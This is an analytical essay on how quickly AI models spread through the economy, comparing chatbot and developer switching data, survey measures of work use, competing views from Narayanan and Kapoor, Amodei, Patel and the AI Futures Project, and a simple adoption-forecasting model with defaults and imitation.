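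Much of the increase comes from AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks instead of answering single questions. In June, Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other work, generated 64% of the tokens written for OpenAI's business customers. An agent that spends an hour rewriting a program may write hundreds of times more than a chatbot answering a question, so a firm that hands work to agents can move far up the ranking without its staff making more requests. OpenAI warns that tokens are an imperfect measure of business value, since a short answer can be worth more than a long one.

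All these firms could use the same models, so access can't explain the gap, though different kinds of work may explain some of it. OpenAI attributes the gap to the leaders changing the things around the technology, which is close to the explanation historians give for electric power. In the top firms, 21% of weekly users had connected the models to company data and tools through plugins, compared with 9% at typical firms, and 19% used skills (reusable instructions for a task), compared with 3%.

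OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that six months after a firm adopted ChatGPT, its early-career employees were sending 13 more messages a week than its executives. Early-career staff have fewer established routines to change, but they may also do more of the writing and research that a chatbot helps with.

An earlier edition from the same year, OpenAI's *How frontier firms are pulling ahead*, put the gap at 3.5 times, up from 2 times a year before. It defined the leaders as firms at the 95th percentile, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the later ones. It found that sending more messages accounted for only 36% of the leaders' advantage, and that the rest came from longer and more complex requests. A forecaster who counted only users or messages would therefore miss most of the difference between these firms.

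### Moving between chatbots

ChatGPT lost much of its lead in twelve months. Its share of visits to AI chatbot websites fell from 77.6% to 53.7%, while Gemini's rose from 7.3% to 26.7% and Claude's from 1.4% to nearly 8%, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year*, which used estimates from the web-data company Similarweb. Claude gained especially fast in the most recent month, rising from 6.0% to 8.9% by 26 May 2026, PPC Land reported.

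Most of the gains by ChatGPT's rivals probably came from new visits and not from people abandoning ChatGPT, because the whole market was growing. The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* reports that visits to AI websites rose 70% in a year. If there were 100 visits before and 170 afterwards, ChatGPT's went from about 78 to 91, Gemini's from 7 to 45 and Claude's from 1 to 13. This estimate is rough because the 70% compares averages over whole years. Fortune (2026) also reported that ChatGPT's traffic in January was still below its October peak.

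User counts support this. Hale (2026) reported in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* that ChatGPT had lost its majority of the market but still had over a billion monthly users. The app-data firm Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT held more than half of the market until January. By early summer, it had 1.1 billion monthly users and 46.4% of the market, compared with 662 million and 27.7% for Gemini and 245 million and 10.3% for Claude (Monavista Daily, *ChatGPT потерял половину рынка из-за Gemini и Claude*, 2026, in Russian).

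Dividing each user count by its share gives a total of about 2.4 billion in all three cases. So the shares seem to be based on the sum of every app's users, which counts a person who uses two apps twice. If a ChatGPT user starts using Claude as well, ChatGPT's share falls even though ChatGPT hasn't lost any users.

The counts don't show how many people use several chatbots. Using both a chatbot and a search engine is common, since 95% of ChatGPT's users also use Google, according to EMARKETER's *Google and ChatGPT’s shared audience lets AI influence discovery without unseating search*. Adding a second chatbot is just as easy, because the main ones have free versions and people don't have to cancel the first.

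Smaller companies' market shares depend heavily on the measure. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had 15.2% of the app market in early 2026 in the data Fortune used, but only about 3% of web visits in Similarweb's data. Web visits also exclude people who use Gemini inside Google's other products.

It's hard to tell from Gemini's rise how much defaults matter, because Google improved the model while also putting it in front of people who already used its products. Claude is a better test because Anthropic doesn't make a phone, browser or search engine on which to preinstall it. Its share of visits still grew more than fivefold in a year, which required millions of people to hear about a rival and try it. Google users almost never tried Bing, perhaps because they thought they already knew what it was like, whereas chatbots were new enough that many people hadn't settled on one.

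Tools that import a user's history from another chatbot, which Anthropic and Google both offer, may have helped a little. They can't have started the change, since Gemini's traffic jumped 28% in December 2025, before Google announced its tool. They also move only part of what a long-standing user builds up. During 2026 OpenAI let people link ChatGPT to their bank accounts and medical records, work on shared documents in it, and sign in to other companies' products with their ChatGPT account. Someone who switches can bring over a list of remembered facts but has to set up all these connections again.

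Customers have to do some of this work even when a company moves them between its own products. OpenAI shut its web browser, Atlas, in August 2026 and told users that bookmarks, open tabs and browsing history wouldn't transfer automatically. They had to export their passwords to one app and their bookmarks to another.

### Developers who change models, and those who stay

Companies that build on AI models seem to switch between them much faster. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) analysed records from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can call hundreds of models through one interface, and from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. On OpenRouter the most-used model typically led for only a few months. None of the ten leading models in December 2025 had existed ten months earlier, and four months earlier they had 20% of the market between them.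 Anthropic, Google and xAI each led at some point in the year.

As with chatbots, fast growth can change models' market shares without anybody switching. Suppose developers send 100 requests a day, all to model A. Four months later, newly built apps add 400 more a day, all to model B. A's share has fallen from 100% to 20%, but every original customer still uses it.

When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, both were popular without immediately taking use from other models. New versions of Anthropic's Sonnet mostly replaced older versions of Sonnet. Those Sonnet users did switch models, but they stayed with the same supplier, which is easier than moving to a rival.

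Azure's records of individual firms show considerable loyalty. In any given month, more than half of the firms used only one model. The share that used several rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025, but most of those firms still relied on one model for over 90% of their use. Demirer and colleagues conclude that firms generally use other models to experiment rather than as permanent second suppliers.

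OpenRouter's customers are probably more willing to switch models than most, because it attracts start-ups and programmers and its selling point is that it makes switching easy. The Azure data are biased the other way, because Azure's closed models came mainly from OpenAI and xAI during the period studied, and a firm that also bought Claude from Amazon would have looked as if it had only one supplier. Two of the four economists work at Microsoft and a third works at Amazon, and both companies sell access to models.

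Developers often decide that they don't need the best model. On both services, at least 90% of use went to models well below the most capable one available. Programmers chose models close to the frontier, but people translating text or running role-playing games used much weaker ones, presumably because those were cheaper and good enough. For such tasks, a better frontier model doesn't change what people use until it makes an adequate model cheaper.

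By late 2025, a model as good as the best of 2023 cost about a thousandth as much, yet the average price developers paid per token barely changed during 2025. They must have spent much of the saving on better models, so they do respond to quality where it's useful to them. Price alone doesn't determine which models they choose. Open-source models, which anyone can download and run, cost about 90% less than closed models of similar measured ability but never reached 30% of use. Developers may have good reasons that benchmarks don't capture, such as reliability, but habit or caution would produce the same data.

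*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), OpenRouter's own study, also finds both rapid uptake and lasting loyalty. New open-source models often reached large-scale use within weeks, which the researchers take as a sign that switching is easy. But for some models, a group of early users stayed far longer than people who arrived later. The researchers call this the "Glass Slipper" effect, after Cinderella, and think it happens when a new model is the first to meet a need.

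Early users may stay with a model for reasons other than a good fit. They have had the longest to adapt their software to it, so leaving would also take them the most work. They may also simply be more committed than people who come later to try a model everyone is talking about. Telling these explanations apart would take the kind of evidence that Allcott and colleagues gathered for search, for example from an experiment that offers some developers free help to move.

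### Which obstacles differ

Defaults move ChatGPT users to new models but usually keep developers on old ones. Someone who ignores ChatGPT's settings gets each new model as OpenAI releases it. A developer's software names a model in each request and normally keeps using that model until someone changes the name. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it kept the model available through the API, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

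Developers have more reason than consumers to follow new models, though. They pay for every token, so a cheaper model lowers their bill, and they can run a thousand of their own past requests through a new model and count the errors. A person with a free or flat-rate chatbot saves nothing by switching and has to judge quality from a few conversations. The risk of misjudging a product whose quality is learned through use should therefore hold back consumers more than developers.

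Switching costs also differ between developers and consumers. On OpenRouter, a developer can try another model by changing a name, but still has to check that the product works with it, because a model that is better on average may do worse on the task that matters or return answers in a form the software can't read. This testing is a complement, and a developer has to repeat it with each new model. Consumers have almost nothing to test, but when they switch they lose a chatbot's familiar manner and perhaps its memory of them, and both losses tend to grow the longer they use it.

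How quickly consumers get a better model depends largely on a few companies' decisions about defaults, speed and cost. Among developers, it depends on thousands of separate decisions about whether the improvement is worth the testing. Many people also use AI through apps that other firms have built on an API. When the developer switches an app to a new model, every user gets it at once, usually with no way to switch back.

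## How fast AI will spread: three positions

People on all sides of the debate over how fast AI will spread accept that a better model can go unused for a while. They disagree about how long that delay will last once models can do much more than they do now. Some expect decades, and others a few years at most. A third group thinks people blame slow adoption when the real problem is that models aren't capable enough.

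### Decades

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electric power. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. They argue that however fast models improve, people, organisations and safety rules have to change before most of the effects arrive.

Safety concerns slow the spread of AI most where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor cite earlier work that listed about 50 uses of software to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Most used simple, decades-old statistical methods, and none used the kind of model behind chatbots. This caution is often sensible. Epic, which makes hospital software, had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed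 two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly identifying cases that doctors already knew about.

Organisations also depend on unwritten knowledge, which *Lab vs. Life*, Second Thoughts' analysis of the essay, calls the "how we do things here" details. An AI system has to learn these by working inside the organisation, where its errors cost money. AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars have taken more than two decades to develop because nobody could let them crash millions of times.

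Narayanan and Kapoor think people mistake instant availability for use. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but took roughly another year to reach 200 million. They argue that AI seems to be spreading faster than it is because anyone can try a new tool on the day it appears, so people constantly have to decide whether to use one, and they mostly decide not to. When home internet was new, its price and slow connections let most people put off deciding about it for years.

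The two haven't changed their view as models have improved. In July 2026 Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a machine-learning conference that the obstacles "are not things that will be solved in the lab". He thinks today's models could do a wide range of valuable work once regulation, office software and working habits catch up, which might take a couple of decades. Some AI researchers suggest an even longer timescale. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI’s impact?*, writes that the revolution could take a century. He had just spent a few weeks away for his wedding, when it would have been easy not to think about AI at all.

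### Very fast, but not instant

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described two steep curves in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). The first is the growth in what models can do, and the second, a little way behind, is their spread through the economy. He expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, though with limits.

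Amodei guesses that within one to three years there will be "a country of geniuses in a data center", meaning a very large number of AI systems as able as Nobel prizewinners. He called this roughly a 50/50 hunch. After that, he thinks it could take a year or two, or at most five, for trillions of dollars in revenue to arrive. His estimate of the lag is therefore perhaps a tenth of Narayanan and Kapoor's.

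His main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A developer can set it up quickly, and Amodei sees no good reason for developers at large firms to start later than those at start-ups, yet they start many months later. A large firm's lawyers and security staff have to approve the tool, and its leaders have to understand it well enough to justify the cost to managers below them. Amodei imagines a company with 3,000 developers deciding whether to spend $50 million, or almost $17,000 per developer. A company can reasonably want an explanation before spending that much. Even so, he says, many large firms are taking shortcuts in their usual purchasing process because the tool is so productive.

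Amodei has also had to bet money on how fast AI will spread. Anthropic began 2026 with revenue of about $10 billion a year, after growing about tenfold annually. Two more years at that rate would bring annual revenue to $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Data centres take a year or two to build, so he had to decide how much computing to buy before he knew whether that growth would continue. If he bought enough for $1 trillion and revenue grew only fivefold a year, Anthropic would take in $250 billion a year and owe $1 trillion. He therefore bought far less, although he thinks the technology itself is nearly ready.

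This makes his claim that the lag is real more credible, since being wrong about it would cost him sales. It adds less credibility to his claim that the lag is short, which an AI company's investors would like to hear.

### Patel's comparison with hiring

Patel told Amodei that diffusion is "cope", a comforting excuse people give when a model can't do something. Patel (2025) makes the same argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He expects human-level systems in the next decade or two, but he thinks today's models earn little because they can't yet do most jobs.

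Patel compares AI with a new employee. Companies hire people all the time, although hiring is slow and risky. A recruit needs months to learn the job, and employers can't easily tell a good applicant from a bad one. An AI system could read a company's messages and files in minutes. Copies of it could share what they learned, and a company that had tested one copy would know what the others were like. Yet companies still pay people more than $50 trillion a year. Patel argues that if AI could do the same work, companies would find it easier to take on than people, so they must still rely on people because AI can't do that work.

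This is a good reason to doubt that onboarding alone could delay a truly capable AI for decades. But it leaves out the complements that make hiring people possible. Companies have had generations to develop contracts, training courses, management and insurance for human workers, and courts know who is responsible when an employee makes a mistake. Even if an AI system learned the job in ten minutes, the company still wouldn't know who was responsible for the system's errors.

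The adoption of Claude Code is also a problem for Patel's view. Start-ups and large companies can buy the same product for the same kind of work, so a difference in the product's ability can't explain why start-ups adopt it months earlier. Patel accepted in the interview that diffusion might cause a slight slowdown. He and Amodei are therefore fairly close on the length of the lag, and disagree more about what today's models lack.

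### The boldest adopters

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon begins to improve itself and becomes far more capable than people. In the summer of 2025, the group replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The two sides disagree mainly about self-improvement, which the group expects within two to ten years and thinks would remove most other limits. The group also argues that AI was already spreading quickly because the most aggressive adopters, not the most careful, set the pace.

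On this view, the sepsis tool belongs to an older kind of AI. A hospital had to buy it, connect it to its records and train its doctors, so the hospital set the pace of adoption. But a doctor needs no one's approval to type a treatment plan into ChatGPT and ask what is missing. Scott Alexander, a doctor and one of the group's writers, says he and a growing number of his colleagues regularly use language models. The group argues that because a chatbot is general and in some ways like a person, people can consult it in their work much as a lawyer consults a paralegal.

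The group supports this with surveys of professionals, some more convincing than others. It cites a 2024 study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. But the AI as Normal Technology newsletter cites an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, often for jobs such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Both surveys may be right, because "clinical decisions" can include looking up a drug interaction. They are also too old to be good evidence of how doctors use AI now.

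The group also reports that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in one year. A whole profession rarely changes its habits that fast, and a change in who answered the survey, or in what counted as AI, could produce the same jump. Its figure of 62% for programmers looks sound, since programmers are near or above 80% in Equitable Growth's more recent data from the national survey of workers. Its remaining figure, that 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, is high compared with the figure for all American employees. Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* (2026) reports a Gallup poll of 23,717 people in which 28% of employees used AI that often in February 2026. The gap is probably partly because government employees do more desk work.

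The same data from Equitable Growth also support the case for caution. Measures of what AI can do predict that 61% of medical secretaries would use it, but only 16.8% do. Workers also use it less than expected for prescribing treatments and checking documents for compliance. The economists who run the survey point to privacy rules and the consequences of errors. So individual doctors may use AI without going through their hospitals, but staff who handle sensitive records mostly don't.

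How much the boldest adopters matter depends on what one wants to forecast. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the AI-risk researcher Ajeya Cotra says that AI would not replace every job until the most conservative adopters had taken it up, whereas its first explosive consequence needs only one adopter. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence is about the economy as a whole, where averages matter. The AI Futures Project cares most about a few powerful users, such as the AI companies themselves, and averages are a poor guide to how those users behave.

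### Users or hours

Narayanan and Kapoor's best-known statistic is that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. Both numbers come from a national survey by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming, whose later estimates are higher. In a column for Equitable Growth, they now put the share of adults at 45% for that month, and the FRED Blog gives their estimate of assisted hours as 4.1% for that quarter.

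The rise since then, to 6.3% by the second quarter of 2026, is about 28% a year. That is fast for something so many people already use, but far below tenfold.

Other surveys give very different results for the same period, mostly because they count different things. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares a Census Bureau survey of firms with surveys of workers and executives. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) reports that nearly 90% of adults who use generative AI use it every week, but only about a quarter use it every day. The table lists these results in order.

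| What the survey counts | Who and when | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any use of generative AI | US adults, May 2026 | 62% | Equitable Growth |
| Any use of AI at work | US employees, February 2026 | 50% | Tom's Hardware |
| Use for work in the previous week | US workers, second quarter of 2026 | 39.2% | The FRED Blog |
| Use at work at least several times a week | US employees, February 2026 | 28% | Tom's Hardware |
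| Firms that have adopted AI | US firms, end of 2025 | 18% | Allen |
| Daily use | US adults, May 2026 | about 15% | Calculated from Stanford Digital Economy Lab |
| Work hours with AI assistance | US workers, second quarter of 2026 | 6.3% | The FRED Blog |
| Work hours saved | US workers, second quarter of 2026 | 2.2% | The FRED Blog |

People can quote the first row to show that AI is everywhere, or the last to show that it has barely begun. Intensity of use is the better measure for judging effects on wages and output, which favours Narayanan and Kapoor. Breadth matters more for some other questions. If a million people each ask a chatbot one question before choosing a medicine, their work hours won't change, but their health might.

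The AI Futures Project makes a similar objection to counting hours. It notes that Amazon changed shopping even though most people spend only a few minutes a week on it. It also mentions press reports, which the government denied, that a chatbot may have suggested the formula behind President Trump's 2025 tariffs. If the reports were true, one short session would have affected world trade. This is a fair point about importance, but it doesn't help predict productivity, because most sessions have much smaller effects.

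Work use of AI fell in one of the three surveys that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks. Between May and July 2026, researchers asked senior executives in seven countries about the next three years. On balance, only 4% of firms expected to go from using no AI to using some, and executives in most of the countries expected their use of generative AI to fall. These executives may be poor forecasters, but their answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that company leaders everywhere are rushing to catch up.

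AI use can climb quickly within one kind of work. Among scientists, generative AI assisted 3.9% of work hours in the second quarter of 2025 and 10.1% a year later, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* (2026). But the figure had been 12.7% in the quarter before, so the series fluctuates, probably because the survey reaches few scientists.

### What AI revenue measures

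Amodei's evidence for fast diffusion is Anthropic's annual revenue, which he says went from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9–10 billion in 2025, with a few billion more added in January 2026. *February 2026 News* (2026), a monthly list of links by the writer Gwern, quotes a consistent announcement Anthropic made that February, which said that revenue was running at $14 billion a year and had grown more than tenfold in each of the past three years. Both accounts come from Anthropic, so they aren't independent, but the company was raising $30 billion and had legal reasons to get such a number right.

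In *What are we scaling?*, Patel (2025) treats the gap between AI companies' revenue and the pay of knowledge workers as evidence that the models still lack important abilities. The same $14 billion in revenue is about 3 cents for every $100 of the $50 trillion that companies pay workers.

Revenue is a poor measure of ability, though, because many users pay nothing and competition pushes prices down. AI companies could collect only a small fraction of what their products are worth, even if the products were excellent. American workers estimate that AI saves 2.2% of their hours. If that were true of all the work in Patel's $50 trillion, the saved time would be worth $1.1 trillion a year, nearly 80 times Anthropic's revenue. The real figure is surely lower, because workers elsewhere may use AI less and people often overestimate the time they save.

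Fast revenue growth doesn't show that most customers are using AI more, either. Suppose a company has 100 customers who each pay $10. The next year, 95 of them still pay $10, and five hand large projects to AI agents and pay $1,810 each. Revenue has risen tenfold, from $1,000 to $10,000, while 95% of the customers have changed nothing. Something like this seems to be happening among OpenAI's business customers, where the gap between the heaviest users and typical firms widened quickly in 2026. A company's revenue can also grow because it takes business from rivals.

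Anthropic's revenue supports the AI Futures Project better than it supports Amodei. It shows that some customers can increase their use extremely fast. In November 2025, The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* used the Census survey to estimate that the share of Americans using AI at work had fallen by one percentage point to 11%, with the sharpest fall at the largest firms. The Census Bureau changed its method late that year, which may partly explain why the 18% in Allen's note is higher. Still, Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold in the same year.

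### Whether AI makes itself easier to adopt

If AI can supply many of its own complements, which electric motors could not do, the history of slow diffusion is a poor guide to how fast AI will spread. Patel, Amodei and the AI Futures Project all think Narayanan and Kapoor go wrong on this point.

Software is the best place to check, because programmers adopted AI agents early. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, describe the job as a sandwich. Engineers decide what to build, write it, and then deliver it, which means testing it, fitting it into customers' systems and answering for it when it breaks. AI has shortened the writing step, but Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the work to begin with.

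If writing code takes a third of the time on an engineering job, and deciding and delivering take the rest, AI that makes coding ten times faster cuts the total time to 2/3 + 1/30 = 70% of what it was. Engineers then get about 1.4 times as much done. Even if AI wrote code instantly, they would get at most 1.5 times as much done. But if AI made coding ten times faster and also halved the time for deciding and delivering, the job would take about 37% as long, and engineers would get about 2.7 times as much done.

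Amodei accepts the same arithmetic. He told Patel that AI coding models gave Anthropic a total speed-up of perhaps 15 to 20% in February 2026, up from about 5% six months earlier. He believes the models are moving on to the rest of the job, including setting up systems, testing features and writing documents. Narayanan says the two outer layers aren't shrinking and may be growing, because faster coding means more software to plan and check. Neither has published a measurement of those layers over time, which would be the most useful number in this dispute.

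Patel asked Amodei why, if coding tools were so good, there was no visible boom in new software. He also cited a study in which experienced developers thought AI had sped them up, although they were getting about 20% less done. Amodei replied that Anthropic is under too much commercial pressure to fool itself about this. The study tested older tools, so it is weak evidence of how well current ones work, but it is a better reason to distrust people's own estimates of the time they save, including the 2.2% above.

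Unreliability is another obstacle, and it has been slow to shrink. Narayanan's team compared models from three leading companies over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Narayanan gives the example of an agent that gets 70% of tasks right. If it always succeeds on the same 70 tasks in every 100, a company can hand those over, but if it fails unpredictably, somebody has to check everything.

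Suppose two AI agents each score 70% on a benchmark and complete 70 of 100 tasks at work, but staff can predict only the first agent's failures. Each task takes a person an hour to do and 20 minutes to check. With the predictable agent, staff spend 30 hours on the tasks it can't do. With the unpredictable one, they spend about 33 hours checking all 100 tasks and 30 hours redoing the failures. That total of about 63 hours is less than the 100 hours needed without an agent, but more than twice the time needed with the predictable one.

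Chatbots do seem to have made it easier to start using AI. A doctor or programmer can try one without asking anyone, which was never true of a sepsis tool. Relying on one is harder, because someone has to check its output, give permission and take the blame for mistakes. Gallup finds that workers use AI more where managers support it and the organisation has built it into the work, and a better model doesn't make managers more supportive. But managers may also have become supportive because their workers were keen, so the link doesn't prove that support causes use.

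### Missing ability or habit

Patel thinks the most important ability AI lacks is continual learning, or getting better at a job by doing it, as people do. He has tried for years to build AI tools for his podcast. He says a model might do a seven-out-of-ten job of picking clips from a transcript, but he can't coach it the way he would coach an employee, so he still hires people.

Amodei answers that a model can read a million words or so at once, which would take a person days or weeks, and that this replaces much of what people learn on the job. A programming agent reads the whole codebase and doesn't need six months to get used to it. Patel replies that code is a special case, because programmers write down most of what matters and few other jobs leave such a complete record. Patel's objection seems right to the extent that tacit knowledge slows AI down, and on this point he is closer to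 Narayanan and Kapoor than to Amodei.

The two also disagree about how soon models will learn on the job. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that wouldn't be solved in the next few years. Amodei said in August 2025 that it might be easier than it looked, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel still wrote about it as something to come. He expects it to change how firms become locked in to their AI suppliers. If a model spent a year learning how a company works, replacing it would be like losing an experienced employee, so the ability that made AI worth adopting would also make it harder to switch to a better model.

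The survey evidence separates ability from habit better than either man's experience does. If models couldn't do the work, they would fail everybody who does the same job. But Equitable Growth's economists found that people doing similar tasks differ widely in how much they use AI. Measures of what AI can do explain about half the variation between occupations but do little to predict which individuals use it. Special education teachers and laundry workers use it at roughly twice the predicted rate. Inexperience probably explains some of the differences between individuals, as the economists' finding about long-standing users suggested.

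In the survey, no more than 70% of workers used AI for any single task, even in jobs where nearly everyone used it for something. And the boldest companies, which have had access to every model and plenty of reasons to cut costs, still employ many people. Habit can't easily explain that. What AI can't yet do probably limits how far the keenest users can go, while habit and inexperience explain why most people are far behind them.

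If so, better models would raise the limit immediately, and the average would follow slowly. This forecast differs from all three positions and implies a widening gap between users, as seen in OpenAI's business figures.

### What would change their minds

Narayanan has been specific about what would change his mind. He told Cotra he would find it "super convincing" if a small team built an agent reliable enough to do somebody's shopping or plan a wedding, even one too slow and expensive to sell. He also said he would substantially change his views if AI companies began letting their systems lead teams, make purchasing decisions and move large sums of money. The newsletter acknowledges that the thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say they plan to keep testing for this. In their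 first attempt, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had written.

The newsletter also says that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change readers' view of the thesis. This is consistent, because the thesis is about AI's effects and not its abilities, but it means that only data on use can count against it. One test is the share of work hours that AI assists. If that share grows 28% a year, it will stay modest for a long time. If it started doubling every year, it would pass 50% by mid-2029, and "decades" would be hard to defend.

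Amodei predicted that powerful AI would be compelling enough for revenue to grow three- to tenfold a year, even from hundreds of billions of dollars. He would be wrong about how fast AI spreads if models reached the level he describes but the whole industry's revenue only doubled each year, or if large companies kept trailing start-ups by years instead of months.

Patel's claim would be wrong if a model could learn a job as well as a person does and companies still spent years hiring people for that job. Nobody can test this until such a model exists, so for now his position is the hardest of the three to refute. He could make his claim easier to test by naming jobs that he thinks today's models already do as well as people, since his argument implies that companies should be quickly giving those jobs to AI.

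The AI Futures Project wrote in 2025 that its figures on professional use of AI were "the lowest they will ever be". Use has mostly risen since, but that was never the main disagreement. The group's position would be weaker if the boldest adopters kept multiplying their use of AI but did no better than slower competitors.

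## Building habit into a deployment forecast

People who expect AI to spread over decades and people who expect it to take a few years can use the same simple model to express their disagreement. The model divides the people who don't use a capability into those who can't use it yet and those who could but haven't started. Better AI mostly shrinks the first group, while new defaults, free trials and word of mouth shrink the second.

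### A model with two numbers

Let E be the share of a population that could use a capability now, meaning that they have access to it and it would help with something they do. Let h be the fraction of the remaining eligible non-users who start in a given month. Then after t months

use = E × (1 − (1 − h)^t)

Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of the population is eligible (E) and that 3% of the eligible people who haven't started do so each month (h). In the first month, 1.8% of the population starts. After a year, 0.97^12, or about 69%, of the eligible people still haven't started, so use is about 18%. After two years it is about 31%.

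The switching rule is already included in h. If 10% of eligible non-users think about the capability in a given month, and 30% of those decide it's worth the trouble, h is 3%. A reminder raises the 10%, and an obvious improvement raises the 30%.

| h | Use after one year | Use after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 13% |
| 3% | 18% | 31% |
| 10% | 43% | 55% |

Over a single year, h usually matters more than E. Even if everybody could use the capability, only 31% would be using it by the end of the first year if h were 3%.

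Real data only loosely constrain E and h. According to Allen, the share of American workers who use generative AI for work rose from 31% to about 41% in the year to November 2025. That implies an h of about 3.3% if E was 60%, or about 1.8% if E was 80%. Both versions predict 44 to 45% for May 2026, and the same survey then found 45%. This is a weak test, because a straight line through the two earlier points does as well. For November 2030, though, the first version predicts 58% and the second 67%. So a forecaster needs a more precise estimate of E to forecast five years ahead than one year ahead.

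The model also wrongly assumes that all eligible non-users are equally likely to start. Suppose half of them never consider starting and the other half start at a rate of 6% a month. The first month looks the same as before, but use after two years is 23% instead of 31%, and it never passes 30%. This is a realistic concern, since Allcott and colleagues estimated that about a third of search users never pay attention. A forecaster who extends the first few months' growth will tend to overestimate later use.

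If 1% of users also stop using the capability each month and might later come back, use levels off at 45% instead of 60%. At 45%, the number of people who start each month (3% of the remaining 15%) equals the number who stop (1% of the 45%).

### When the default changes

Suppose that at month 12 the company turns the capability on for everyone, and 80% of the eligible people who weren't already using it keep it. That group is about 42% of the population, so use jumps from 18% to about 52%. If 3% of the remaining eligible non-users had instead adopted it each month, reaching 52% would have taken more than four further years.

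The 80% assumption may be too high. In the search experiment, 46% of those who changed their default were still on Bing two months later, and at that rate, use would be only 38%. But those people were giving up a search engine that most of them preferred. A new feature in an app that people already use doesn't have to replace anything they like, so more of them might keep it.

A forecaster would see no sign of the jump in the first twelve months of data. Free users' use of reasoning models in ChatGPT had stayed under 1% for months before the app began choosing models itself, and the company later reversed that decision. Changing a default is a business decision, so it needs its own probability. If a forecaster gives it a 30% chance of happening by month 12, the average forecast is about 28%, which describes neither outcome well. It's better to publish both forecasts, 18% without the change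 and 52% with it, along with the probability.

A default reaches only people who are already eligible. If a software company switches on an AI feature that a hospital hasn't approved, the hospital's staff still can't use it.

### From users to hours

Forecasters can estimate effects on work by multiplying the share of users by the share of their hours that the capability affects. In the American survey data, weekly users spend roughly 16% of their working time with AI. At that rate, 18% use means that AI assists about 2.9% of all working hours, and 52% use means about 8.3%.

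The second figure is probably too high, since people who start using AI because of a default are likely to be less keen than people who sought it out. If the default group uses AI for only 4% of their time, the total is about 4.3% of hours. Nearly three times as many people would then be using AI, but assisted hours would have risen by less than half.

Time saved is about a third of assisted hours in the same survey. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026) reports time savings of 1.6% of all work hours in early 2025 and 2.2% a year later.

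Forecasting output and jobs takes a further step, for which there is little evidence. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, by Highfill and Samuels, compared the reasons American firms gave for using AI in 2016–18 with what later happened in their industries. TechInformed reported that industries where firms wanted to automate labour did not see a statistically significant fall in labour's contribution to growth. The industry data are coarse and could miss a real effect, but nine in ten executives surveyed for *Firm Data on AI*, by Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026), also said AI had had no impact on their firm's employment or productivity over three years.

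### The same jump in three markets

Forecasters should run this model separately for each market, because h and E differ so much between them. When a much better AI model comes out, developers can test it that afternoon, but consumers have to notice it in a menu, and some firms can't use it until a regulator or a compliance department agrees. The table uses invented numbers for each market.

| Market | E | h | Use after one year | Use after two years |
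|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 80% | 10% | 57% | 74% |
| Consumers, with no change of default | 60% | 3% | 18% | 31% |
| Regulated firms, with approval after 12 months | 0%, then 40% | 2% | 0% | 9% |

E depends on the task as much as on the industry. Finance is heavily regulated, yet Allen reports that 63% of its workers used generative AI for work in late 2025, the highest share among five large American industries. The share of financial firms using AI to produce goods or services more than doubled in the year to September 2025. A bank can let analysts summarise reports long before it lets a model approve loans, so the last row fits loan approval better than it fits banking as a whole.

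### When users copy one another

So far, each person's chance of starting hasn't depended on what anybody else does. The marketing scholar Frank Bass made the opposite assumption in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), where the timing of a first purchase depends on how many people have already bought. He tested the idea on eleven household products, and it gave good predictions of when their sales peaked. In the notation used here, his model is

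chance that a remaining non-user starts = p + q × (share of eligible people already using it)

Here p is the tendency to start without an example to follow, and q is the strength of imitation. If q is zero, the model reduces to the earlier one, with h equal to p. If p is zero, it gives the logistic curve that Griliches fitted to hybrid corn.

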